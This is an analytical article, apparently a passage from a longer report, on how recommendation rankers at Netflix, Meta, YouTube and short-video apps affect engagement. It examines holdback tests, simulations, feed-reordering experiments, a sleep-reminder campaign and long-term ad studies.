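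The platform in the sleep-reminder experiment scored several million candidates and served 10 to 20. If it picked the best 15 of 3 million, their average score would be 4.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the selection would deliver 3.6 or 8.5 bits at the same two correlations. On Instagram Reels, retrieval accounts for about 18 of the nominal bits, and the later stages, which are more accurate, account for fewer than 7.

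Both correlations are assumptions. The Monolith paper's test on public ad-click data allows a rough check. The model gave a random click a higher probability than a random non-click about 79.8 percent of the time. If scores for clicks and non-clicks are normally distributed with equal spread, and clicks occur 3 percent of the time, that rate corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2 between score and click. The score's correlation with a viewer's underlying chance of clicking would be higher, because a single click or non-click is mostly noise.

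Even so, the figure is a weak guide to how well a video feed picks for one person. Accuracy over all users partly reflects how well the model separates people who click a lot from people who hardly ever click, which is easy and doesn't help it choose between two videos for the same user. The figure also covers only items that people saw. The correlation could be higher in the full pool, which contains many obviously unsuitable videos, or lower, because the model was trained on few examples of the kinds it rarely shows. A better measure would be the correlation within each user's candidates, calculated on a random sample of the pool.

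### What volume buys the launch loop

Volume is easier to value in the launch loop, where more users let engineers detect smaller effects. The factor of 16 in the rule of thumb for test sizes comes from the error rates that experimenters commonly accept, a 5 percent risk of declaring a difference when there is none and a 20 percent risk of missing a real one. Those rates correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors, so that

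Users per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / effect² ≈ 16 × variance / effect²

If the standard deviation equals the mean, detecting a 10 percent change takes 1,600 users per group, and detecting a 0.2 percent change takes 4 million. An app with 100,000 users, half in each group, can reliably detect a change of about 1.8 percent or more, so it would miss most of the improvements that large platforms launch.

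The assumption about the standard deviation is realistic for time in the app. In the week before the sleep-reminder test, mean usage among the 200,000 users Luo and colleagues sampled was 0.99 standard deviations. Other measures vary more from person to person. For use between 1 and 5 a.m., the standard deviation was about twice the mean, so a test needs about four times as many users as one for time in the app. For time spent on live streams, it was nearly three times the mean, so a test needs more than eight times as many.

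Measuring rare responses takes even more data, though heavy use helps supply it. For a response that occurs once in 10,000 displays, detecting a 0.2 percent change takes about 40 billion displays per group. 14 million people watching 400 videos a day would produce that many in a week. This calculation treats every display as independent, which understates the data needed because the same person's responses resemble each other.

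Real launches do have effects this small. Meta said in July that its largest single improvement to Reels ranking so far had raised Instagram sessions by 0.15 percent. If sessions vary about as much as time spent does, a test would need 7 million users per group to detect that increase reliably. The total of 14 million is under 1 percent of Instagram's daily users.

A platform with 400 million users could run 50 tests at once, each with two separate groups of 4 million. If each test lasts a week, that makes 2,600 tests a year. Each decision to keep or drop a change carries at most one bit, so these decisions yield at most 2,600 bits a year, while the likes alone could carry 31 billion bits a day. But these decisions reflect things that a single response can't show, such as whether people came back more often that week. The supply of changes to test is also growing. Meta uses language-model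 agents to test ranking changes, and it said that launches from these agents increased in the first half of 2026.

When a platform runs many tests at the usual threshold, about 1 in 40 useless changes will look like an improvement. Changes that help a little will look better than they are if they pass. Suppose a change adds 0.05 percent, and engineers test it on 4 million users per group. It will pass about one time in ten, and in those cases the measured gain will average about 0.17 percent, more than three times the true one. Adding up the measured gains from a year of launches can therefore overstate the total considerably. A platform can get a better estimate from a holdback test, which keeps some users on an old ranker for comparison, as Netflix has done.

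## Measuring how much engagement the ranking adds

There are four main ways to measure how much engagement a ranker adds. In a holdback test, a platform freezes the ranker for some users while everyone else gets the updates. A platform can also downgrade the ranker to an older or simpler one, or remove it and order posts by a plain rule such as newest first. Finally, platforms and outside researchers can disturb the order of posts and see whether people stay longer or leave sooner. Because these methods compare the ranker with different alternatives, correct results for the same service can be as far apart as 0.2 percent and 16 percent.

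### Freezing the ranker

*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports a holdback test that Netflix ran on 8,559,252 subscribers for 60 days, from February to April 2025. One group kept the recommender as it stood before the test, and the other got each update as Netflix released it. In these routine updates, engineers changed the design of the ranking models, reweighted plays, watch time and ratings in training, added separate rankers for particular parts of the interface, and revised the input data. The holdback test measured the combined effect of these changes, which Netflix had already tested individually.

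The group with the updates watched 0.37 percent more hours and played something on 0.21 percent more days, so they watched about 0.16 percent longer on the days they watched. For someone who watches an hour a day, the total gain is 13 seconds a day. But Netflix users watched 97 billion hours in the first half of 2026, and 0.37 percent of that is about 2 million hours a day.

The test was large enough to detect effects of this size, but only by a small margin. It could reliably detect a change as small as about 0.19 percent, assuming Netflix split the subscribers evenly and viewing varies from person to person about as much as time in a short-video app does.

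These gains probably come from the launch loop alone. Aridor and colleagues define the frozen group by its version of the system, and the old models presumably kept training on new viewing, since a recommender that stopped training in February would have no viewing data on a series released in March. If so, the 0.37 percent leaves out whatever the training loop adds, which could be much more.

To assess the quality of the additional viewing, Aridor and colleagues counted a title as completed if the user watched at least 15, 30 or 45 minutes of it on the first day, or the whole title if it was shorter. Users with the updated ranker completed 1.3 percent more titles at each threshold and gave 0.57 percent more thumbs up, so they found more titles that they liked enough to continue watching.

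The average title was no better, though. Users with the updates started 1.2 percent more distinct titles, so thumbs up rose only about half as fast as the number of titles tried. The share of titles that users watched for at least 30 minutes fell slightly, as did the share that got a thumbs up, while the shares for 15 and 45 minutes didn't change measurably. Aridor and colleagues suggest that the additional titles were marginal titles that users would not have played without the better recommendations. In support, they found that the more titles a user plays, the worse the later ones fit. When they tried to correct for this, they couldn't tell whether the newly played titles were better or worse than the ones they replaced.

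### Downgrading it

Going back to a ranker from ten years ago would cost Netflix a lot of viewing, so Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, simulated the change. They built a model of how a person decides what to watch on a given day, fitted it to 35 days of viewing by about two million American users, and then changed the recommendations inside the model. In simplified form, the chance that a user plays title j is

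P(j) = wⱼ / (1 + sum of w over all titles), where wⱼ = e^(taste match + recommendation bonus)

The 1 in the denominator stands for watching nothing on Netflix that day. The taste match depends on what the user has watched before. The recommendation bonus applies only if the title appears in a prominent part of the home page, and its size depends on where the title appears. Engagement here is the chance that the user plays anything that day, so it corresponds to days with a play in the holdback test, not to hours.

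Netflix recommends titles to people who would probably like them anyway. To separate the effect of the recommendation from the user's taste, Zielnicki and colleagues compared users with similar histories who saw different recommendations. The recommendations differed partly because Netflix adds some randomness to its pages. The researchers then replaced the recommendations with each of three alternatives. One was matrix factorization, the method Netflix used about ten years earlier, which recommends titles whose embeddings match the user's.

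| Replacement for the current recommender | Change in engagement | Gain of the current recommender over it | Change in concentration of viewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | 19% | −2.5% |
| The most popular titles | −12% | 14% | +42.5% |
| Matrix factorization | −4% | 4% | +37.5% |

The concentration measure is the sum of the squares of all titles' shares of viewing, so it rises when a few titles take a larger share. The third column is calculated from the second, since an increase from 84 to 100 is 19 percent.

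The same recommender adds 19, 14 or 4 percent to engagement, depending on the baseline. These gains are far smaller than the roughly 80 percent of viewing that Netflix attributes to recommendations, because that figure counts every play that began on the home page, and most of those plays would have happened anyway. With random recommendations, people could still search, continue a series they had started, or find something among a hundred titles on the page. A Netflix engineer once guaranteed that the company's recommendations would beat random titles, and the simulation suggests that random titles would retain 84 percent of engagement.

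Zielnicki and colleagues checked the simulation against an experiment with eight groups of about a million users each, in which Netflix showed some categories of title more often and others less often for five weeks. The model predicted fairly well where viewing shifted, with a correlation of 0.86 between the predicted and measured shifts. But the changes in recommendations were about as large as those in Netflix's routine tests. Replacing the whole page with random titles is a far larger change, so the check supports the 4 percent figure better than the 16 percent one.

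The simulation used a plain, untuned matrix factorization, and a well-tuned one would presumably lose less than 4 percent. But the recommendation bonus reflects users' trust in the current recommender. After a few weeks of random suggestions, people would probably stop looking at them, so Zielnicki and colleagues think their estimated losses are likely too small.

### Adding up the gains

The two Netflix results are hard to reconcile. Ten years contain about sixty periods of 60 days, and if each had added 0.21 percent to days with a play, the gains would have compounded to about 13 percent. In the simulation, the gain since matrix factorization is about 4 percent, which would take less than 0.07 percent per period. Two months is less than 2 percent of ten years, but Aridor and colleagues note that their two months of updates achieved about 5 percent of the ten-year gain.

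One explanation is that improvements overlap. Suppose one update finds a user a better comedy for Friday evening and another finds them a better documentary. Either alone might get the user to watch something that evening, but both together still produce only one day with a play. Separate tests of the updates would each show a gain, and adding those gains would overstate the combined effect. A holdback test avoids this problem for updates within its 60 days, but not for updates in different periods.

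Some updates may also be upkeep. The catalogue, the interface and viewers' habits all change, so a frozen ranker can fall behind even if the new one is no better than the old one was in its day. Upkeep appears as a gain in a holdback test, and it does benefit the platform, because viewing would have fallen without the update. But even after sixty updates of this kind, the ranker would be no better for its time than the first one was. The simulation leaves upkeep out, because Zielnicki and colleagues recomputed the matrix factorization on recent data. Aridor and colleagues report that the effect of the updates was stable or growing during the test, which could mean that improvements were accumulating or that the frozen version was falling behind.

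The two months may also have been unusually good. Netflix runs holdback tests periodically, and this is a single result with its own margin of error. Or progress may have sped up, which would make the ten-year average lower than the recent rate. Overlap and upkeep seem more likely to be the main reasons, since both should affect any mature system, but the published figures can't separate them.

A platform could check whether the gains from successive tests overlap by freezing the ranker for one group for a year and comparing the loss in engagement with the sum of the gains from six consecutive two-month tests. A sum well above the loss would suggest overlap. Engineers could also refit the year-old design to current data and test it against the latest version to see how much of the year's work was upkeep.

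Until someone does this, multiplying the gain from one launch or quarter by the number of launches or quarters is not a reliable way to estimate the total gain. If the simulation is right, it would overstate Netflix's ten-year gain about threefold.

### Removing the ranking

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, tested removing the ranking on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. In a sample of consenting users, some saw the newest posts first for three months while others kept the usual ranking. Those with the time-ordered feed spent substantially less time on the platforms and were less active there. This was a real experiment, unlike the Netflix simulation, and it lasted much longer than the one-week tests that platforms often use for launches.

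A time-ordered feed is also a ranker, so the lost time does not measure the total contribution of ranking. It ranks posts only by when they were posted, which favours accounts that post often. Guess and colleagues found that people with the time-ordered feed saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms. On Facebook they also saw less uncivil content, and more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. The experiment therefore compared two different selections of posts. Some of the lost time may be due to what the time-ordered feed promotes, and some to the lack of predictions about what each user would like.

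Users' own following habits probably also made the time-ordered feed worse. Someone who has used a ranked feed for years can follow hundreds of accounts without much harm, because the ranker hides most of their posts. When the ranking stops, all of those posts appear. People might eventually unfollow the accounts that post most and get a feed they like better, but three months may be too short for that.

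Time order is hardly usable as a baseline for a short-video feed, because most of the videos come from accounts the viewer doesn't follow and the newest of hundreds of millions of uploads is close to a random one. A list of popular videos is a better baseline. It uses other people's responses but no data about the viewer, so the difference between it and the full ranker shows what personalization adds. In the Netflix simulation, that difference was 12 percent, three times the loss from going back to matrix factorization.

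The right baseline depends on who is asking. Engineers deciding whether to keep a new model need to compare it with the old one. A regulator who wants platforms to offer a feed without personal data needs to know how much engagement a popularity list or a time-ordered feed would get. The person who tried to switch off YouTube's recommendations wanted to know how they would spend their time without any, which none of these tests measures.

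### Disturbing the order

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) changed the feeds of Facebook, Reddit and X without the platforms' help. For six months around the 2024 US presidential election, 9,386 participants used a browser extension that intercepted posts before they appeared and sent their text to the researchers' server. The server reordered, removed or added posts and sent the list back. Each participant got either one of five alternative rankings or, in the control group, the platform's own. The control group's posts went through the same server with the same half-second delay.

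The alternatives were meant to reduce hostility between political camps. Two only reordered the posts the platform had sent. One of these moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and the other also moved down posts with insults or moral outrage. The remaining three added new posts or replaced political posts with new ones. One used posts that challenge stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans, another used posts that a language model predicted both sides would value, and the third used articles from credible news sources. Across all five, an index of hostility between the parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations, a small but statistically significant drop.

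The extension also recorded how long each site was the active page. On average, the alternatives reduced active time by 0.37 minutes (about 22 seconds) a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes (about 12 seconds) a day on Reddit. On X, active time rose by 0.32 minutes (about 19 seconds) a day.

The effects are surprisingly small given how much the feeds changed. The two versions that only reordered posts the platform had already chosen moved the average post by about 30 percent of the length of the list, or 15 places in a list of 50. Nearly all the selection happens earlier, when retrieval cuts an enormous pool to a short list, so the result is weak evidence of how much the ranker as a whole adds. It does suggest that the final order affects time spent less than one might expect, which is consistent with the small test in which shuffling TikTok's lists made no difference to how engaging people found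 them.

The simplest explanation for the increase on X is that its ranking was not already maximizing time spent. If it had been, no other order of the same posts would have increased that time. Small changes would have reduced it very little, because a curve is nearly flat at its peak, and large changes would have reduced it a lot. Stray and colleagues conclude from the X result that one can't assume every platform has reached the point where anything better for society is worse for business.

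That reading may be right, but the extension changed all three feeds at once, so people who found Facebook and Reddit less interesting may have moved to X. The results for the separate versions fit this explanation. Four of the five appeared to reduce time on Facebook and Reddit and increase it on X. The fifth, with posts that both sides would value, had no significant effect on Facebook or Reddit and significantly reduced time on X. Five versions are too few to be conclusive, and an experiment that changed only X would be a much better test. Some of the added time on X could also have come from participants' phones, because the extension worked only on desktop computers.

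Falling short of the maximum for time would also not mean that X's ranker is weak, because X's value formula counts many other responses too. A feed that optimizes for several responses will normally get less of any one of them than if it optimized for that one alone. Stray and colleagues also mention an experiment that switched users of X between its ranked and time-ordered feeds, with mixed results for engagement.

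More time on X didn't mean participants were happier with what they saw. Across the three sites, the alternatives slightly lowered (by 0.038 standard deviations) an index built from questions about meaningful connections, useful learning and bad experiences. The two versions that added news or challenged stereotypes accounted for most of the drop.

### What Meta's figures measure

The 0.15 percent rise in Instagram sessions that Meta reported on its July 2026 call came from a single update to Reels ranking, which combined faster computation with a design that uses more of each user's history. On the same call, Susan Li, the company's chief financial officer, said that time on Instagram had grown by double digits in a year, "largely driven by improvements to our Feed and Reels recommendations". *Meta offers insights on individual platform growth* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes her as saying in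 October that the third quarter's launches had "increased Reels time spent by over 4%". She attributed part of the increase to a model that ranks sequences of Reels together instead of scoring each one separately.

The 0.15 percent, 4 percent and double-digit figures are not directly comparable. The 0.15 percent is the effect of one launch on visits to the whole app. Time spent may have risen by more, because sessions can get longer without becoming more frequent. The 4 percent covers several launches and only time spent on Reels, and some of the added time probably came from other parts of Instagram. If Reels made up half of all time on Instagram and half of the added Reels time came from the rest of the app, a 4 percent rise in Reels time would raise total time by 1 percent.

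How Meta arrived at the 4 percent also matters, and Li didn't explain it. If the company compared users who got all the launches with a group that got none, the figure is the same kind of measurement as Netflix's holdback test. If it added up the results of separate tests, the figure is probably too high, because tests tend to overstate the effects of the launches that pass them, and those effects may overlap.

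The double-digit growth has no comparison group, so it includes the effects of everything that changed in a year, such as new users, new features, events in the news, and gains or losses by rival apps. Four quarters at 4 percent would compound to 17 percent, so ranking could conceivably account for most of the growth. But the same compounding gives about three times the right answer for Netflix, and executives speaking to investors have reasons to credit growth to expensive investments in AI.

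Even so, the 4 percent is about ten times Netflix's gain in view hours over 60 days, and the differences in method may not explain the whole gap. The ranker makes far more decisions with short video. Someone who watches a two-hour film has made one choice, while someone who spends two hours on Reels may see several hundred videos, and they may keep watching longer if the ranker picks each one slightly better.

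### Novelty, rival apps and other people's feeds

Several errors can affect all of these tests, even well-run ones. One is that people may respond to a change because it is new. A feed with unfamiliar topics can attract attention for a week and then bore people, or it can annoy them until they get used to it, so a one-week test can't distinguish a lasting gain from a brief one. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a new ranking. Their test and Guess and colleagues' test both lasted long enough to cover most of that adjustment. Netflix's 60-day test fell somewhat short of three months, although the effect showed no sign of fading.

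When users spend more or less time on one app, the difference usually comes from or goes to something else, such as another app. If a worse feed makes someone spend ten minutes less on Facebook and six minutes more on another app, their total screen time falls by only four minutes. Facebook cares about the ten minutes, but the change in total screen time is more relevant to someone worried about how much time feeds take up. The Netflix figures have the same limit, because the simulation counts both watching another streaming service and going to bed as watching nothing on Netflix.

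The result would be different again if every app removed its ranking. People who left Facebook would find no better feed elsewhere, so Facebook might lose less than ten minutes, while total screen time could fall by more than four minutes. A test on one app can't measure this, however many users the test includes.

The same problem exists within a single app. In nearly all of these experiments, only a small share of users gets a different feed. Those users' friends post and reply as before, and creators still make what the ordinary ranker rewards. If everyone had a time-ordered feed, many people would spend less time in the app and probably post less, so feeds would get emptier and time spent would fall further. But creators might post more often, since each new post would go to the top, and that could fill the feed again or make it tiresome. Even the direction of these knock-on effects on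 time spent is therefore hard to guess. Stray and colleagues say their design can't estimate such effects, though they expect that applying their rankings to everyone would reduce hostility more than their test did.

A baseline can also benefit from the ranker it replaces. A list of popular titles on Netflix reflects what people watched with good recommendations, which helped reveal which titles appeal to many viewers. A platform that had never had a personalized ranker would have less information about its catalogue, so its popularity list would be worse. The 12 percent loss therefore estimates what would happen soon after Netflix switched to a list, and the gain over a Netflix that had never personalized anything might be larger.

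### Strong selection with small effects on time

The Netflix simulation suggests that rankers select well despite the small percentages. Zielnicki and colleagues compared the chance that a user plays a title Netflix recommends to them with the chance that an average user plays the same title without a recommendation. They attributed 51.3 percent of the difference to selection, meaning that Netflix picks users who were more likely to watch the title anyway. Another 6.8 percent was exposure, the effect that recommending the title would have on an average user. The remaining 41.9 percent was targeting, meaning that the users Netflix picks respond more to the recommendation than an average user would.

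Exposure alone roughly triples an average user's chance of playing a title, and from this one can work out the approximate size of the whole difference. Call the average user's chance without a recommendation 1. A recommendation to that user raises it to 3. If this increase of 2 is 6.8 percent of the difference, the whole difference is about 29. A user to whom Netflix recommends the title is then about thirty times as likely to play it as an average user who doesn't see it recommended. Without the recommendation, the same user would still be about sixteen times as likely. (The shares are averages over many titles, so these multiples are rough.)

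That is strong selection, but replacing the recommender with a popularity list would reduce engagement by only 12 percent. The formula for the chance of a play shows how both can be true. If a user watches something on 60 percent of days, the weights of all titles add up to 1.5. A title with a weight of 0.03 then has a 1.2 percent chance of a play on a given day. If a recommendation triples its weight, its chance rises to 3.5 percent, but the chance that the user watches anything rises only from 60 to 60.9 percent. About 40 percent of the title's gain is new viewing, and the rest replaces viewing of other titles.

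A better ranker usually adds even less than this, because it replaces one recommendation with another. Suppose an update stops recommending that title and instead recommends one with a weight of 0.04 before the bonus. If the weights again add up to 1.5 before the update, the new title's chance rises from 1.6 to 4.8 percent and the old one's falls from 3.6 to 1.2 percent. Total engagement rises only from 60 to 60.3 percent, which means the user watches on about one more day a year.

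The holdback test shows the same pattern in real data. The concentration of Netflix's recommendations fell by 5.7 percent and that of viewing by 1.2 percent, as people moved from the biggest hits towards moderately popular titles. These changes are several times larger than the 0.37 percent change in hours. Matrix factorization would increase the concentration of viewing by more than a third and reduce engagement by 4 percent. A ranker can therefore have a large effect on filmmakers even if it has little effect on how long people watch.

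The more someone already watches, the less room there is for growth. In the formula, a user who watches on 90 percent of days can increase their number of viewing days by at most a ninth, and only about a tenth of what a recommended title gains is new viewing. The typical user in the sleep-reminder experiment already spent 1.8 hours a day in a short-video app, and work and sleep limit how much more time such people can spend there. A much better ranking might show them videos they like far more and still add only a few minutes.

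Netflix's percentages do not carry over to short video, however. Netflix has about 7,000 titles in the United States, many of which people know by name and can search for, and its home page offers about a hundred of them at a time. A short-video feed draws on hundreds of millions of videos that almost nobody has heard of and plays them one after another. Most people would probably leave within minutes if the videos were random, so the loss should be far greater than 16 percent. The gain from ranking would be smaller against a list of popular videos, and that comparison would better measure how much personal data adds to the time people spend.

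## Finding what the loop misses: options never shown and effects that come late

The comparisons so far test a ranker against an older one, a simpler one or none. They can't measure how much engagement a ranker misses, because a video that no version of it shows gets no responses in any group. Showing each user many videos doesn't solve this. Suppose a user sees 400 videos a day and one in a thousand is about cooking, or 12 a month. Telling a 1 percent like rate from a 5 percent one takes more than ninety videos, so the ranker would need over seven months to learn the user's rate for cooking videos from their own likes. Other people's responses can shorten this time, but only if the ranker has shown those people the videos.

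More data also helps less with effects that take months to appear. Someone who gradually tires of an app may stop opening it long after seeing the recommendations that put them off, and no single recommendation will have contributed much to the decision.

### Reminders to sleep that kept people watching

For the sleep-reminder campaign, 28 celebrities recorded clips of under thirty seconds, telling viewers in a friendly way that it was late and time for bed. The platform randomly assigned 10 percent of its registered users to a treatment group. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, between 1 and 5 a.m., its ranker added a fixed bonus to the score of every reminder for those users. The bonus made a reminder more likely to reach a user's feed but didn't guarantee it, and the bonus ended once that user's feed had shown one reminder.

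Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 treated users with 100,000 others. The treated group's late-night use was 14.75 percent higher during the campaign, and its total use was 2.18 percent higher. For someone who spends 1.8 hours a day in the app, that increase in total use is a little over two minutes a day.

The change to the feed was tiny. Luo and colleagues describe it as at most one of the 400 recommendations a typical user gets in a day. Since the bonus ended after one reminder, the change was at most one in about 3,200 recommendations over the eight days. A reminder reached the feeds of only 18.5 percent of treated users, compared with 2.3 percent of the control group. If the additional 16 percent account for the whole effect, getting one reminder raised their late-night use by 93 percent and their total use by 13.5 percent.

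The effects also outlasted the campaign.

| Period | Effect on late-night use | Effect on total use |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign week | +13.8% | +2.1% |
| 1 week later | +6.9% | +0.9% |
| 4 weeks later | +5.0% | +0.9% |
| 6 weeks later | +4.8% | +0.9% |
| 8 weeks later | +3.6% | No clear effect |

The campaign-week figures differ slightly from the ones above because they come from weekly rather than daily totals. The late-night effect was still nearly four standard errors from zero in the eighth week. The later effect on total use is much less certain, because it was only about two standard errors from zero in any one week.

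The reminders may have worked as intended on some people. Among users who had not opened the app at night in the week before the campaign, late-night use was slightly lower in the treated group, although the difference was only marginally significant.

### Why one video might matter

Luo and colleagues argue that the old ranker had shown some users too little celebrity content, and so had collected few responses that could have corrected the mistake. In what they call forced exploration, the reminder produced new responses, the ranker took these into account, and the feed fitted those users better even after the bonus had ended.

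The formal model has one kind of content. Let θ be the share of the feed for this content that would suit a group of users best, λ the share the ranker gives it, and m₀ the platform's current estimate of θ. Before the campaign, λ equals m₀. Viewing depends on how close λ is to θ, and new responses move the estimate part of the way towards θ.

Viewing = h(1 − (θ − λ)²)

New estimate = (1 − ω)m₀ + ωθ

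Here h is an increasing function, and ω is the weight given to the new evidence. This weight grows when users see more of the content. The platform changes the feed only if the expected gain exceeds a fixed cost, so small changes in the estimate leave the feed as it is. Luo and colleagues call this range of estimates the inaction zone.

Suppose 50 percent would suit the users best, the platform's estimate is 20 percent, and the feed changes only if the estimate moves by more than 10 points. Ordinary responses with a weight of 0.2 move the estimate to 26 percent, so the feed stays the same. Responses from the campaign with a weight of 0.5 move it to 35 percent, so the feed changes. If h returns its input, viewing rises from 0.91 to 0.98, about 7 percent.

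However, the model includes only one round of ordinary responses. If the platform kept its evidence and later rounds were equally informative, the estimate in this example would reach 30 percent after two rounds and 33 percent after three, which is enough to change the feed without a campaign. A ranker therefore stays stuck only if ordinary responses carry almost no information about the content, or if the platform discards old evidence. Otherwise, the campaign speeds up a correction that would have happened anyway. This would be consistent with the fading effects, but so would changing tastes.

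A literal fixed cost also fits poorly with a training loop that updates parameters automatically, but Luo and colleagues use the term to stand for anything that keeps a platform from responding to weak evidence.

### Other explanations

The best evidence for the account is that the feeds changed. In the eight weeks after the campaign, games' share of recommendations was 3.9 percent larger in the treated group than in the control group, and anime's was 2.5 percent larger. Books lost 2.4 percent of their share and cars lost 1.8 percent. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity content before the campaign tended to gain the most. Celebrity entertainment gained only 0.6 percent, which seems low for the category the ranker had supposedly undersupplied.

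Luo and colleagues consider several explanations that don't involve the ranker learning anything. If the reminders had merely been persuasive, novel or attention-grabbing, their effect should have faded quickly and stayed close to the reminders. A more serious possibility is that the clips advertised the celebrities and made people want related videos. Users should then have become more likely to play the celebrity-related videos in their feeds, but plays became more likely in almost every category, with no clear link to celebrity content. The researchers take this as a sign that the ranker had also become better at picking videos within each category.

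The campaign had no measurable effect on live streams, which the short-video ranker does not handle. This is evidence against another possible explanation for the pattern, that people had come to like the app more.

Habit is harder to dismiss as an explanation. The reminders may have kept some people up late, and staying up may then have become routine. Luo and colleagues object that habit would repeat old viewing patterns rather than reshape the feed across dozens of categories. But the ranker takes time of day into account, so someone who starts watching at 3 a.m. may get more games and fewer cars without any change in what the ranker has learned about them. Comparing what the feed showed the two groups at the same hour would help separate these explanations.

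The theory also predicts the largest changes for users who had previously received a moderate amount of celebrity content, because the ranker's predictions were least certain for them. The estimated increase in celebrity content was 1.1 and 1.7 percent for the two moderate groups, about zero for the group that had received the most, and 0.6 percent for the two that had received the least. The differences between groups are not statistically significant, so this test gives little support either way.

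The platform assigned users at random, so the rise in use is well established, but the explanation for it is plausible but unproven. If the explanation is right, the old ranker was well short of its maximum. Total use rose 2.18 percent, several times what most published launches achieve, and the increase came from one type of video that reached a sixth more of the treated users. Other undersupplied content could increase use further. Even so, a ranker 2 percent or more short of its maximum could be far better than a popularity list.

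The true effect could also be larger than the estimate. The same ranker produces both groups' feeds, so the control group may have benefited from what the ranker learned about the treated group.

### What deliberate exploration adds

Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, tested deliberate exploration on one of the retrieval models that supply candidates to YouTube's main ranker. The usual version always picked the most probable videos. The exploring version kept the top few and drew the rest at random from the next most probable, favouring those the model rated higher.

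The randomness alone did not measurably change viewing time. To test whether the data helped, the engineers gave 5 percent of users the exploring version and trained its model partly on their responses. Viewing time was 0.07 percent higher than with a model trained on the same amount of ordinary data.

That is about a thirtieth of the sleep-reminder effect on total use. The exploring model was only one of many sources of candidates, which diluted its influence. It also drew from videos it already rated fairly highly, because the engineers expected fully random recommendations to include inappropriate ones. This kind of exploration has little downside, but it is unlikely to find a whole category that the model wrongly rates low.

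### Correcting for what the old ranker showed

Engineers can also learn more from the responses they already have. In reinforcement learning, a system learns from the rewards that follow its actions, and a policy is its rule for choosing those actions. Chen and colleagues used a policy that gives each video a probability of being recommended. REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method, adjusts these probabilities directly to increase expected reward. It raises the probability of a recommended video in proportion to the reward that followed. But an older policy chose the videos in the logs, so a mediocre video that it recommended constantly will have collected many small rewards, while an excellent one that it rarely recommended will have collected few.

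The remedy, off-policy correction, multiplies each logged example by

Weight = probability under the new policy / probability under the old policy

Chen and colleagues illustrated this with ten items worth 1 to 10 points. The old policy recommended the worst item most often, 10 times in 55, and the best item once in 55. Training without the correction produces a policy that recommends each item in proportion to its value multiplied by its old frequency, so the best item gets 4.5 percent of recommendations, the same as the worst. With the correction, training converges on always recommending the best item.

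But the correction can't work for items the old policy never recommended, because there are no responses to multiply. It is also unreliable for items the old policy rarely recommended. If the new policy would recommend a video in 1 case in 100 and the old one did so in 1 in 10,000, each response is multiplied by 100, so a single chance view can skew the model. YouTube's engineers therefore capped the weights at about 20. When they raised the cap to about 148, viewing time fell by 0.52 percent.

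In a live test, the corrected model picked nearly three times as many of its videos from outside the old favourites. People watched 0.53 percent more videos, but viewing time didn't change measurably. Chen and colleagues conclude that users were enjoying themselves more, but that seems a generous interpretation of people watching more videos in the same time.

### Effects that arrive after the test

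People gradually learn to ignore ads on search pages if they see many poor ones, and become more willing to click if they see good ones. Google's staff call these changes ads blindness and ads sightedness. They develop over months, so a short test can't detect them well. Suppose a page with more ads gets 20 percent more clicks at first. If users then become 20 percent less likely to click any given ad, clicks end up 4 percent below where they started.

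Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) argue in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* that running the test for longer isn't enough. The immediate effect of showing different ads varies with the season and with other updates, and even small variations can hide a slow change in the users. Google's solution was to let the test run for months and then show both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference in clicking must come from what the groups had seen before.

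This gives an answer only at the end, so Google added a way to follow the change from day to day. Each day it picked a fresh set of users who normally saw the ordinary ads and gave them the test version for that day only. These users and the long-term test group saw the same ads, but only the second group had had time to change. In ten such comparisons, users' willingness to click moved quickly at first and then levelled off, roughly along the curve

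Change after t days = final change × (1 − e^(−t/T))

where T sets the speed. If T were 60 days, a one-week test would capture 11 percent of the final change and a three-month test 78 percent.

Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, report that the changes depended on the quality of the ads people had seen or clicked, including the pages the ads led to. In 2011 Google changed its ad auction to account for these long-term effects, and over two years it cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half. Hohnhold and colleagues describe the cut as good for both users and the business. Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, studied the same question for a feed, where ads appear between posts.

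Facebook's analysts found a similar reversal when they tested sending users only a few notifications, chosen partly by predicting which ones users would rate highly in a survey. Visits fell at first, so a platform relying on a short test would have rejected the change. But the analysts kept the experiment running for a year, and use slowly recovered and eventually rose above that of people who got the usual number of notifications (*Analytics at Meta*, 2023).

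Instagram's gain came from changing what its notification model targets. A model that predicts clicks favours sending notifications to people who would have opened the app anyway. If someone opens the app on 55 percent of days without a notification and 60 percent with one, the notification adds only 5 percentage points. For someone who goes from 5 to 20 percent, it adds 15. Meta (2022) describes a model that targets this difference, which allowed Instagram to send substantially fewer notifications with no decline in engagement.

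People tend to find ads and notifications tiresome, so it is easy to believe that sending too many does harm later. Videos in a feed are somewhat different. A feed that gets more watch time from slightly worse videos might also do delayed harm, but these experiments don't establish that it does.

### Stand-ins for the long term

To avoid waiting a year for each decision, platforms look for a measure that moves early and predicts the outcome they care about. Google built one from its ad studies, using the quality of the ads in a short test to predict how users' willingness to click would eventually shift. It then judged new changes partly by that prediction.

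In building the stand-in, Hohnhold and colleagues were "dealing with extremely small data at Google". Google handles an enormous number of searches, but a study of about three months yields only one example of how a short-term change relates to a long-term one. Several of the studies tested similar changes, so there were even fewer independent examples. The team therefore chose simple models that people could interpret. Their model predicted the effects of many changes to ad load and ranking, but changes to page design were much harder to predict.

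A platform can easily mistake a correlation among its users for evidence of what a change will do. Records of hundreds of millions of people may show that those who visit more this week are more likely to remain users next year, but a change that raises visits this week won't necessarily keep people for longer. In the Facebook experiment, early visits moved in the opposite direction from the long-term effect. To check properly whether an early measure can stand in for a late outcome, engineers have to compare the changes in both across many experiments, and each long experiment adds only one data point.

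### Training for later rewards

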